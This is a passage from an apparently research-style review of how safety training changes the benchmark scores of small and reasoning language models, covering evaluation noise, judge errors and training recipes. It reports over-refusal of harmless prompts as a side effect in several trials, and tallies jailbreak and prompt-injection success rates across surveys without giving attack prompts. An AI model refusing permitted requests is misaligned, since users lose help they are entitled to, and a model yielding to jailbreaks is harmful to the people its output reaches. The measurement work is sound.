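Even with pairing, HumanEval can't reliably detect a loss smaller than about 7 points. MMLU and HellaSwag can detect a 1-point loss, but only if the developer runs every question.

Most published studies give only total scores, so readers can calculate only the unpaired standard error. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in the trial by Shi and colleagues, the 2-point HellaSwag loss is nearly three unpaired standard errors, while the losses on MMLU and GSM8K are one or less. All nine scores in the trial fell, which is more persuasive than any of these small losses. If each score were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in 512 tries. The true odds are less extreme because the three scores from one trained model tend to move together.

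Some of the noise comes from the model's answers, because a model that picks its words partly at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, this noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore make a comparison much more precise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, close to the size of the GSM8K sample, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. MMLU doesn't need this averaging when the evaluator reads off the probabilities of the four answer letters, since those don't vary between attempts.

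Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance that comes from the choice of questions. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time at the normal setting, it may do so every time at temperature zero, while a question it gets right 40% of the time may always be answered wrongly. In one of Miller's examples, the variance from the choice of questions triples.

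Treating repeated or related questions as independent can also understate the standard error. An evaluator who puts the same 313 harmful questions inside two jailbreaks gets 626 replies but not 626 independent observations. Miller found this problem in a set of 2,500 questions, which consisted of 250 mathematics questions in several languages. Treating them all as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62.

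### When a model has little left to lose

If a model's score on a four-choice test is already close to the 25% expected from guessing, safety training can destroy much of the model's knowledge while barely changing the score.

Suppose a model can correctly answer a share $k$ of four-option questions without guessing, and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is $0.25 + 0.75k$. A model that scores 58% can answer 44% of the questions without guessing, and losing a quarter of those answers lowers its score by 8.25 points. A model that scores 28% can answer only 4%, and the same proportional loss lowers its score by 0.75 points. An unpaired comparison on the full MMLU test would probably not detect the second loss. A small measured drop in a weak model's score may therefore mean only that the test was too hard for the model.

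The floor at chance level also distorts comparisons between models of different sizes, because smaller models usually start closer to it. One remedy is to divide each loss by the model's original score above chance. In the trial by Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost an average of 2.9% of its above-chance score across the three tests, Qwen2.5-3B lost 4.4% and Llama-3.2-3B lost 6.2%. The smallest model still lost the least, so the floor doesn't explain its smaller loss.

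The lowest possible score on tests with written answers is zero, and many small models score close to that. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured which benchmarks are useful at small scale. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar models, divided by the average score, and noise as how much one model's score varies between copies saved near the end of its training, also divided by the average. The table gives the ratio of signal to noise for models with a billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens from a different collection of text.

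| Benchmark | Ratio using the normal score | Ratio using bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 27.9 | 61.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 |

On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst model is only 1.2 times the random variation in one model's score. The ratio is probably this low because such lightly trained models can solve so few of the problems. It doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solves more than 60% of them, but GSM8K is nearly useless for measuring the safety tax on a model that solves 3%.

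Bits per byte measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, per byte of the answer's text. It can change even when the model still gets the question wrong, and using it raised the ratio on every benchmark in the table.

After safety training, the measure can also help separate lost skill from a greater tendency to refuse. If a model becomes half as likely to begin a normal solution because it is more likely to refuse, that adds one bit in total, or 0.005 bits per byte for a 200-byte solution. A loss of arithmetic skill would add bits throughout the solution. The measure can mislead in another way, because a model that has learned to phrase its solutions differently will also assign a lower probability to the reference solution.

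A longer test isn't always better. Heineman and colleagues got a higher signal-to-noise ratio from 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects than from all of them. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. However, their study compared models pretrained on different text, and the subjects that best separate those models may not be the ones that safety training affects.

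### Random seeds and other small changes

An error bar calculated from the benchmark questions applies to one trained model and leaves out the variation between training runs. Repeating the training with a different random seed changes details such as the order of the examples, which produces a somewhat different model.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this affects safety scores. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with the safety-related questions removed. They ran each combination five times, changing only the random seed. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data and tested each saved version on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

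In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another after four passes through Dolly. That is a difference of about 40 requests between two runs that differed only in their seed. Many papers report improvements of that size from a single run.

Repeated tests of the same model also gave different results, which generally varied more after fine-tuning. For example, a fine-tuned Llama model given the same request twice, for abuse aimed at Asian students, rebuked the user the first time and wrote the abuse the second. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one Llama model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

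Fraser and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to erode safety, and safety training may give steadier results. Guan and colleagues' DPO runs varied less, with an average standard deviation of 1.8 points in one set of experiments. Even with that spread, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

How much the random seed matters depends on the decision. A developer releasing one particular trained model can test that model and ignore those trained with other seeds. Someone claiming that 2,000 safety examples work better than 1,000, or that one method lowers benchmark scores less than another, is comparing training procedures and needs several runs of each with different seeds.

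The test set-up also adds variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that noise from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows. A large test can therefore give a narrow confidence interval around a score that another prompt format would have changed. The same paper cites one study in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points, and another in which differences in hardware and software gave repeated runs at temperature zero a standard deviation of up to 9 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Using the same set-up for both models removes much of this problem, although training can also change how a model responds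 to a given format.

### Judges and incoherent answers

In safety tests, another model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that these judges can fail badly when the tested model no longer writes sensible answers.

One study fine-tuned four chat models with 1, 4, 8 and 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, then tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. Two of the datasets, ARC (school science questions) and BoolQ, teach very short answers. ARC answers are one letter, and BoolQ answers are true or false. Some of the models trained on these datasets began to answer everything that way. One 8-billion-parameter model replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, marked the reply as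 unsafe even though it gave no help.

Measured rates of harmful answers can greatly overstate how much less safe a model has become. After training on ARC, the most accurate version of Qwen3-8B had a measured rate of 35.8%, up from 6.8%. For Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues traced the erratic scores on these datasets to incoherent answers and unreliable judgements, so much of the increase probably reflects a loss of ability to converse.

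Safety training could cause the same confusion. The refusals it uses are short and repetitive, and heavy training on them could leave a model answering everything with fragments or stock phrases. Whether such a model is rated safe or unsafe depends on the judge. Llama Guard marked many meaningless replies as unsafe, but Guan and colleagues instructed their judge to count an unrelated answer as safe, so training that badly damages a model can appear to have made it safer.

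Small models make this problem worse because they become incoherent more easily, even without unusual training, as Yi and colleagues found. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, with the SORRY-Bench judge, which looks for compliance. The two agreed more closely on larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, measured harmfulness often fell during training while compliance rose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect this is because small models give less coherent answers. Part of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a model can comply with a request in a harmless way, for example by writing a very mild insult.

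The choice of harmful prompts can also reverse a conclusion about whether training made a model safer. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of 500 plainly malicious prompts from BeaverTails.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers alongside the safety score. Perplexity measures how badly a language model, in their case GPT-2, predicts a text, and garbled text scores high. A fluent reply to the wrong question can still score low, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

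### Checking the judge by hand

Guan and colleagues tested their judge, the large model DeepSeek-V3.2, against 624 replies that a team member had labelled without seeing its verdicts. The wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference.

| Instructions | Agreement with the hand labels | Safe replies marked harmful (of 258) | Harmful replies marked safe (of 366) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older StrongREJECT rubric | 90.5% | 29 | 30 |
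| Second version | 96.0% | 24 | 1 |
| Final version | 98.6% | 6 | 3 |

The older rubric misclassified 11.2% of safe replies as harmful and 8.2% of harmful replies as safe. At those error rates, a perfectly safe model would appear to have an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.2%, and a true improvement of 10 points would appear as about 8. With the final instructions, the same improvement would appear as 9.7 points.

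The judge's error rates depend on the kind of reply. With the final instructions, it wrongly marked 2.3% of the safe replies as harmful, yet after DPO it marked only one of 313 replies (0.3%) as harmful. It evidently makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on the half-compliant replies that jailbreaks draw from models without safety training. All 624 labelled replies came from models before safety training, so they are weak evidence of how well the judge handles replies from trained models. The 98.6% may also be slightly too high if the team improved the instructions after seeing errors on the same replies.

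The check against hand labels covered only harmful answers. The same judge counted over-refusals using a separate prompt and at most the first 1,000 characters of each reply, and Guan and colleagues report no comparison with hand labels for those counts. The smallest model's rise in over-refusal is too large for a modest error rate to explain, but the exact over-refusal figures are less certain than the harmfulness scores.

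### A minimum evaluation protocol

A developer can guard against most of these problems with a few days of testing on a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

1. **Decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable.** A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that nothing was lost. If the limit is 1 point on MMLU, the whole 95% interval should lie above −1. With a paired standard error of 0.27 points, a measured loss of up to about 0.47 passes. GSM8K is too small to support a 1-point limit with one answer per problem, so the developer needs a looser limit or several answers to each.

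2. **Run the full tests on both models in the same set-up.** The baseline is the model just before safety training. Save every answer, and report how many questions the model newly fails and newly solves, with the paired standard error. Use HumanEval only to look for large losses. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates how many questions a comparison needs, handles related questions correctly and adjusts for multiple comparisons. The adjustment matters because ten tests of an unchanged model have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference.

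3. **Check that the baseline has something to lose.** If it scores within a few points of chance, choose an easier test or add bits per byte.

4. **Measure the noise directly.** Run the unchanged model through the tests twice. Any difference between the two runs is noise, and a safety-training effect of the same size means little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test of this kind.

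5. **Train with at least three seeds before comparing recipes.** Report every result, including the worst. Five seeds, as Fraser and colleagues used, give a better idea of the range.

6. **Use at least two sets of harmful prompts and one of harmless ones.** Include direct requests and jailbreaks, and use XSTest or OR-Bench for over-refusal. Collect several replies to each prompt at the temperature that users will get.

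7. **Label a couple of hundred replies by hand.** Draw them from the models before and after training, hide which is which, and include replies to harmless prompts. Put incoherent replies in a category of their own, so that they count neither as harmful answers nor as refusals. If the judge disagrees with the labels more often for one model than for the other, correct its instructions and score all the replies again.

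## What released models and comparisons across sizes show

Shi and colleagues found that refusal training lowered the benchmark scores of chat models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters by an average of 2.1 points, and the smallest model lost the least. This conflicts with a common belief that safety training reduces small models' performance more. That belief comes largely from two Anthropic papers, published in 2021 and 2022, which compared models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Surveys of released models cover many more systems, but they count harmful answers from finished models and have no earlier versions to compare them with.

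### Where the belief that small models pay more comes from

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, mostly measured the effect of a prompt, not of safety training. The prompt, placed before each question, consisted of 14 invented conversations totaling about 4,600 words, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. None shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. The researchers compared scores with and without the prompt for models of seven sizes: 13, 42, 197 and 810 million parameters, and 2.7, 13 and 52 billion.

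On two tests of Python programming, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, it slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, with no clear trend by size. Askell and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no table of scores. They also found that the formatting of the LAMBADA questions changed the scores far more than the prompt did.

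Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so neither forgetting nor a lack of storage can explain why the small models got worse at programming. Askell and colleagues presume that the long prompt confused the models. A developer who trains safety into the weights doesn't need such a prompt and would avoid that problem.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of the same seven sizes. They averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Without solved examples in the prompt, the small models scored lower after RLHF, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher. With solved examples, the two largest models scored about the same as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues call the small models' losses "severe", but they too present the averages as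 a graph.

The same pattern appeared in programming. RLHF lowered the HumanEval scores of small models already trained on Python code and raised those of larger ones. The team left its 3-billion-parameter code model out of this comparison because its reinforcement learning was unstable. Some of the small models' losses may therefore be due to unstable training rather than their size.

Several features of the 2022 experiment make it a poor guide for the developer of a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model:

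- **Most of the data was not about safety.** The main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harmlessness, so safety made up 31% of it. Bai and colleagues did not measure how much of the benchmark loss came from that part.
- **The feedback came from much larger models.** People compared answers written almost entirely by 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues warn that this may have favoured the large models, which learned from text much like their own.
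- **The models were not yet chat models.** The "before" scores come from models that had only learned to predict text. The measured loss therefore includes the whole cost of turning a text predictor into an assistant, which the developer of a finished chat model has already paid.
- **The question format hurt small models.** The team listed the answer options in the prompt for multiple-choice tests, which tended to lower small models' scores and raise large models' scores.

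The models also had much less pretraining than today's small models. Each was trained on 400 billion tokens, or about 490 per parameter for the 810-million-parameter model. Meta's model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*, reports up to 9 trillion tokens for a model with 1.23 billion parameters, or about 7,300 per parameter. Meta also made its small models by pruning larger ones, and trained the pruned models to match the output probabilities of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, a technique called knowledge distillation.

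Extra pretraining does not clearly reduce the benchmark losses from safety training. It gives a small model more knowledge to lose, and Springer, Goyal and colleagues found at 1 billion parameters that it can make a model more sensitive to later training. The small losses in recent trials are therefore more likely to come from starting with a model that can already chat and from shorter, gentler training than from extra pretraining, though no experiment has separated these causes.

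An older finding by Bai and colleagues about preference models, their name for the reward models used in RLHF, may still apply. When they made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, a 13-million-parameter preference model became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, but a 52-billion-parameter one became only 1.5% less accurate. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. That would fit the results of Guan and colleagues, whose training made over-refusal much worse at 1.5 billion parameters but hardly changed it at 8 and 14 billion.

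### How often released small models give harmful answers

Wang and colleagues tested 59 small chat models from 15 families. They asked each one 70 harmful questions, both directly and with 11 kinds of jailbreak. The attack success rate (ASR), averaged over all 12 tests, exceeded 40% for 61.0% of the models. The Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 models did better, averaging between 20% and 40%. The table gives the rates for some well-known models.

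| Model | ASR, direct requests | ASR, average of all 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 12.9% | 20.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 14.3% | 33.0% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 14.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 47.1% | 33.3% |
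| SmolLM2-1.7B | 44.3% | 52.8% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 75.7% | 68.0% |

Model size explains little of the variation in average ASR. Wang and colleagues ranked the models by both and found a correlation of only 0.11 between the rankings, too weak to distinguish from chance. Models with higher MMLU scores gave fewer harmful answers to direct requests (a correlation of −0.71) but more under some jailbreaks (correlations of up to 0.55). More capable models recognise plainly harmful requests more often, but they are also better at following complicated prompts that elicit harmful answers.

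A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that a model was too weak to answer. Gemma-3-270M, one of the smallest of the 59 models, had the lowest average rate, and two of the jailbreaks drew no harmful answers from it. Wang and colleagues found that the model families that seemed most resistant to complex jailbreaks also gave the answers least relevant to the questions.

Yi and colleagues tested 13 small models on five sets of direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. They conclude that safety tends to fall as models shrink, but their figures for models of the same family do not support this for jailbreaks.

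| Family | Parameters | ASR, direct requests | ASR, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 7.9% | 34.3% |
| | 1.5 billion | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| | 3 billion | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| | 3 billion | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| MiniCPM | 1 billion | 14.5% | 35.9% |
| | 2 billion | 7.6% | 29.9% |
| | 4 billion | 14.1% | 35.1% |

In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the larger models gave more harmful answers under jailbreaks. The MiniCPM models showed no trend with size, either under jailbreaks or when asked directly. Only the Qwen2.5 models became steadily safer with size when asked directly, and most of that improvement came between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

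Absolute rates differ widely between the two surveys. On direct requests, Yi and colleagues measured 2.0% for Llama-3.2-1B, while Wang and colleagues measured 21.4%. They used different judges and questions. Wang and colleagues' 70 questions include financial, legal and health advice and political lobbying, which developers may not have trained their models to refuse. As with general benchmarks, only rates from the same test are comparable.

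Developers often shrink a model further for use on a phone by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Both surveys tested quantized Qwen2.5 models and found that quantization did not weaken safety. In the larger survey, the best-performing method lowered the average ASR by 15.9%. Quantization could still weaken safety in other model families.

### The most striking contrast between two sizes

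*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, February 2026) seems to show a large effect of model size. The researchers gave ten models 94 prompts designed to override their safety behaviour. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 71.3% of them at 1.7 billion parameters and to none at 4 billion. For Gemma 3, the rates were 62.8% at 1 billion and zero at 4 billion. The researchers then tried 73 longer prompts on six models that ran stably enough to test. The last column of the table gives harmful answers as a share of the prompts each model completed.

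| Model | Harmful answers, 94 prompts | Harmful answers, completed prompts out of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71.3% | 8 of 55 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | none completed |
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.8% | 49 of 53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 7 of 42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 36 of 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 34.0% | 1 of 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0% | not tested |

The rates of zero are suspect because Jaiswal and colleagues counted an empty answer as a refusal. They report that some models with a rate of zero, such as Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, frequently returned nothing. They attribute this to an internal safety mechanism that acts before the model begins to write, but a fault in the test software, or a time limit that the larger models exceeded, would also produce empty answers. Qwen3 4B failed to complete any of the 73 longer prompts, which makes a technical fault more plausible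 in its case.

Other results support this. Llama 3.2 3B gave no harmful answers to the first set of prompts, but it gave harmful answers to 69% of the longer prompts it completed, compared with 17% for the 1-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues tested the same two sizes of Qwen3 on direct requests and found harmful answers to 17 and 16 of the 70 questions. Averaged over all 12 tests, the larger Qwen3 model was safer by 10 points, a much smaller gap than 71 against zero.

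The zero for Mistral 7B also looks odd compared with the results of a larger survey. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and ranked an older Mistral family among the three most vulnerable of 13 families. It found no general relation between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, while larger Qwen and Llama models were less safe.

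Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't explain safety. But the larger model in every pair did better on their 94 prompts, so if the zeros were real refusals, the data they cite for that conclusion would suggest the opposite. Reading a sample of the 4-billion-parameter models' replies would show whether they refused or merely failed to answer.

### What developers disclose

None of these surveys could report how much safety data each model had received. Meta describes the later training of Llama 3.2 as several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (in which the model writes several answers and the best ones become training data) and DPO. The model card's description of the training data gives the number of pretraining tokens but not the number of examples used in any of these steps. The card names helpfulness and safety as aims but doesn't give the share of training devoted to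 each.

Google's newer small models are also hard to compare by size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* presents two models for phones and other small devices, E2B and E4B, which can run offline. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 E2B*, the E stands for "effective" parameters. This count leaves out the large table that each layer uses to look up tokens. A comparison that relies on the names therefore understates how many parameters the models store.

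Google's disclosures about safety in its training data mainly concern filtering. The model card for the earlier Gemma 3n lists filters for child sexual abuse material, for personal and other sensitive data, and for content quality and safety. According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, the Gemma 4 technical report says that Google also removed unsafe or toxic model outputs from the data for later training. A developer can't tell from these descriptions how many refusals Google added, or how many harmless prompts that sound harmful it paired with helpful answers.

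Google (2026) also published a summary of Gemma 4's training data on a European template. AIAL, which grades such summaries, gave it a C.

Even Bilibili's unusually detailed report on Index-1.9B gives one combined count of its pairs for safety, writing and instruction following. A developer could supply the missing evidence by reporting the number of safety examples and the benchmark scores of a copy trained in the same way without them.

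### Why released models cannot reveal the effect of size

Two released models of different sizes usually differ in many other ways. Llama-3.2-3B was pretrained on up to 9 trillion tokens and the Phi-3-mini models on 3.3 trillion, yet Wang and colleagues found the Phi-3 models both safer and more capable. They suggest that Microsoft's carefully selected training text might explain this, but warn that the models also have different architectures and safety training. Li, Zhen and colleagues likewise note that the safety data and training methods of the model families in their survey are not directly comparable.

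Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, but a developer may still use a different recipe for each size, and the recipe can matter more than the size. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM, one trained with SFT and one that also had a DPO stage. The average attack success rate was 41.7% for the SFT version and 60.5% for the version with DPO. That gap is nearly twice the one between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the DPO data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals.

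Distillation can also change a model's safety without changing its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had an average ASR of 28.9% in the same survey. The team also tested two models of that size that were not among the main 59 and had been trained on data that included reasoning about safety. Their average ASRs were 6.7% and 1.6%.

Released models are also a selected group. A developer who sees benchmark scores or helpfulness fall during safety training can use less safety data and release the result. The model would then have weaker safety instead of lower benchmark scores, and a survey of benchmark scores would miss the tradeoff. High attack success rates in small models fit this explanation, but they could also occur because developers never tried hard to make those models safe. Researchers who measure only finished models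 cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The same problem affects the link between MMLU scores and refusals of direct requests. Models with higher scores also refuse more of these requests, but this doesn't show that safety training has little effect on knowledge. A company that can afford better pretraining data can probably afford better safety training too, so scores and refusals could rise together across companies even if safety training lowered the scores of every model that received it.

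To isolate the effect of size, researchers would train several models from one family, such as Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the same safety pairs. Before and after training, they would test every model on general benchmarks and on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Guan and colleagues came close to this design with three model sizes, but the models belonged to two families.

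The fairest comparison would save copies of each model during training and compare those that had reached the same attack success rate, for example 5%. Training both models on the same number of pairs doesn't ensure this, because one may become much safer than the other on the same data. If, at the same attack success rate, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had lost a larger part of its above-chance MMLU score than the 8-billion-parameter one, or refused many more harmless prompts, small models would indeed lose more usefulness in reaching the same level of safety.

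## Trials on models that reason before answering

Most of the trials so far used chat models that answer a question fairly directly. A reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes over thousands of tokens, and then answers. Safety training has lowered some reasoning models' scores on reasoning tests by more than 30 points, compared with the 2-point drop that Shi and colleagues measured in small chat models. The largest drops were in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The drops at 1.5 billion parameters were much smaller, but the training was also gentler.

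### A skill learned by copying

Small models usually learn to reason by training on a larger model's outputs. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples from its large reasoning model R1. The resulting R1-Distill models outperformed the small models that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. Because this reasoning comes from fine-tuning, later fine-tuning on text that looks different could disrupt it.

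Scores on the usual benchmarks for these models depend on reasoning before answering. These benchmarks include AIME 2024 (30 competition math problems), MATH-500, and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). As on GSM8K, a model can lose points just by cutting its reasoning short.

### Short refusals and reasoned refusals

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied a two-stage process in which a developer first trains a chat model to reason and then trains it to refuse harmful requests. They skipped the first stage by downloading s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model made from a Qwen chat model. For the second stage, they trained all its weights with SFT for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets:

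- DirectRefusal gives every harmful question the same one-line chain, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- SafeChain gives each harmful question a long chain, written by a larger DeepSeek model, that works out what is wrong with the request before refusing it.

The last column of the table is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

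| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training the model to reason made it far less safe. Fine-tuning it on short refusals restored its safety but lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, to below that of the chat model it came from. Fine-tuning it on refusals that included reasoning lowered the score by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the safety questions.

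Neither dataset included ordinary questions, so the training never showed the model when to keep reasoning at length. After five passes over DirectRefusal, the model had seen 5,000 one-line reasoning chains, and it may have learned to shorten its reasoning on all questions. Measuring how long its chains are on AIME would test this.

Two other 32-billion-parameter models also lost 15 points each on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. One of them, R1-Distill-32B, lost only 1 point after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did less damage because an R1 model generated its text, which therefore resembled what R1-Distill already wrote. But SafeChain reduced R1-Distill's rate of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the training may have changed the model less.

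### STAR-1: a thousand selected examples

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also used 1,000 safety examples, but its models' reasoning scores fell by only 1.1 points on average. The team started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm. R1 then received each instruction with a written policy for its category and produced a chain of reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results on safety, use of the relevant policy rules and soundness of reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The team then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

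All the weights of five R1-Distill models were trained for five passes over the training data. The reasoning average covers AIME, MATH-500, GPQA, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All figures are percentages.

| Parameters | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Reasoning average | MMLU-Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8 → 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 | 34.5 → 33.2 |
| 7 billion | 45.4 → 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 | 49.3 → 49.8 |
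| 8 billion | 55.7 → 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| 14 billion | 64.5 → 95.6 | 70.2 → 68.8 | 65.5 → 65.9 |
| 32 billion | 68.4 → 96.1 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 70.0 → 71.2 |

The smallest model's average reasoning score fell by 1.2 points, and the largest model's rose by 1.3. This is weak evidence for an effect of model size, because an unpaired comparison of two such averages has a standard error of nearly 3 points. AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average. The smallest model solved two fewer of them, which accounts for its whole loss.

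MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so its scores are far more precise. Only the smallest model's score on it fell, by 1.3 points. This drop is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, though small.

The written reasoning in the training examples mattered most for the smallest model. Wang, Tu and colleagues found that deleting it cut the share of safe answers from 90.3% to 54.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 94.6% to 89.5% at 8 billion. An ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model did equally well with or without the reasoning. One-line refusals may therefore work for a small chat model but fail for a reasoning model of the same size.

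A smaller, selected dataset again did better than a larger one. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained on all 40,000 SafeChain examples gave 71.3% safe answers and had a reasoning average of 40.0%, both lower than the model trained on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples.

Training on STAR-1 caused over-refusal. Two of the trained models answered an average of only 68.9% of harmless XSTest prompts. Adding 915 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones to the training data raised this to 78.1%, but the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

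### Why STAR-1 cost so much less

Both studies used 1,000 examples, so the number of examples can't explain the gap between their results. Wang, Tu and colleagues trained at a fifth of the other study's learning rate, and their data came from R1, the model that the R1-Distill models were trained to imitate.

Another trial shows that training on the STAR-1 examples can harm reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B on them at the higher learning rate used in *Safety Tax*. The model's average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 40.7%.

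The learning rate may explain the difference, but the models also differed. The s1 models learned to reason from about 1,000 examples, compared with 800,000 for R1-Distill, so their reasoning may be easier to disrupt. A high learning rate also doesn't always cause a large loss, since R1-Distill-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA when trained on SafeChain at a high rate. The most likely explanation for STAR-1's small effect on benchmark scores is the combination of a low learning rate and examples that reason in a style the models already used. Training one R1-Distill model on both STAR-1 and DirectRefusal, at both learning rates, would show how much the learning rate and the examples each contribute.

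### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues argue that safety data damages reasoning when the model would have been unlikely to write it. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, prompts the model to rewrite each reasoning chain and each answer separately in its own words. They keep the original if the rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, then train the model on the resulting data with ordinary SFT.

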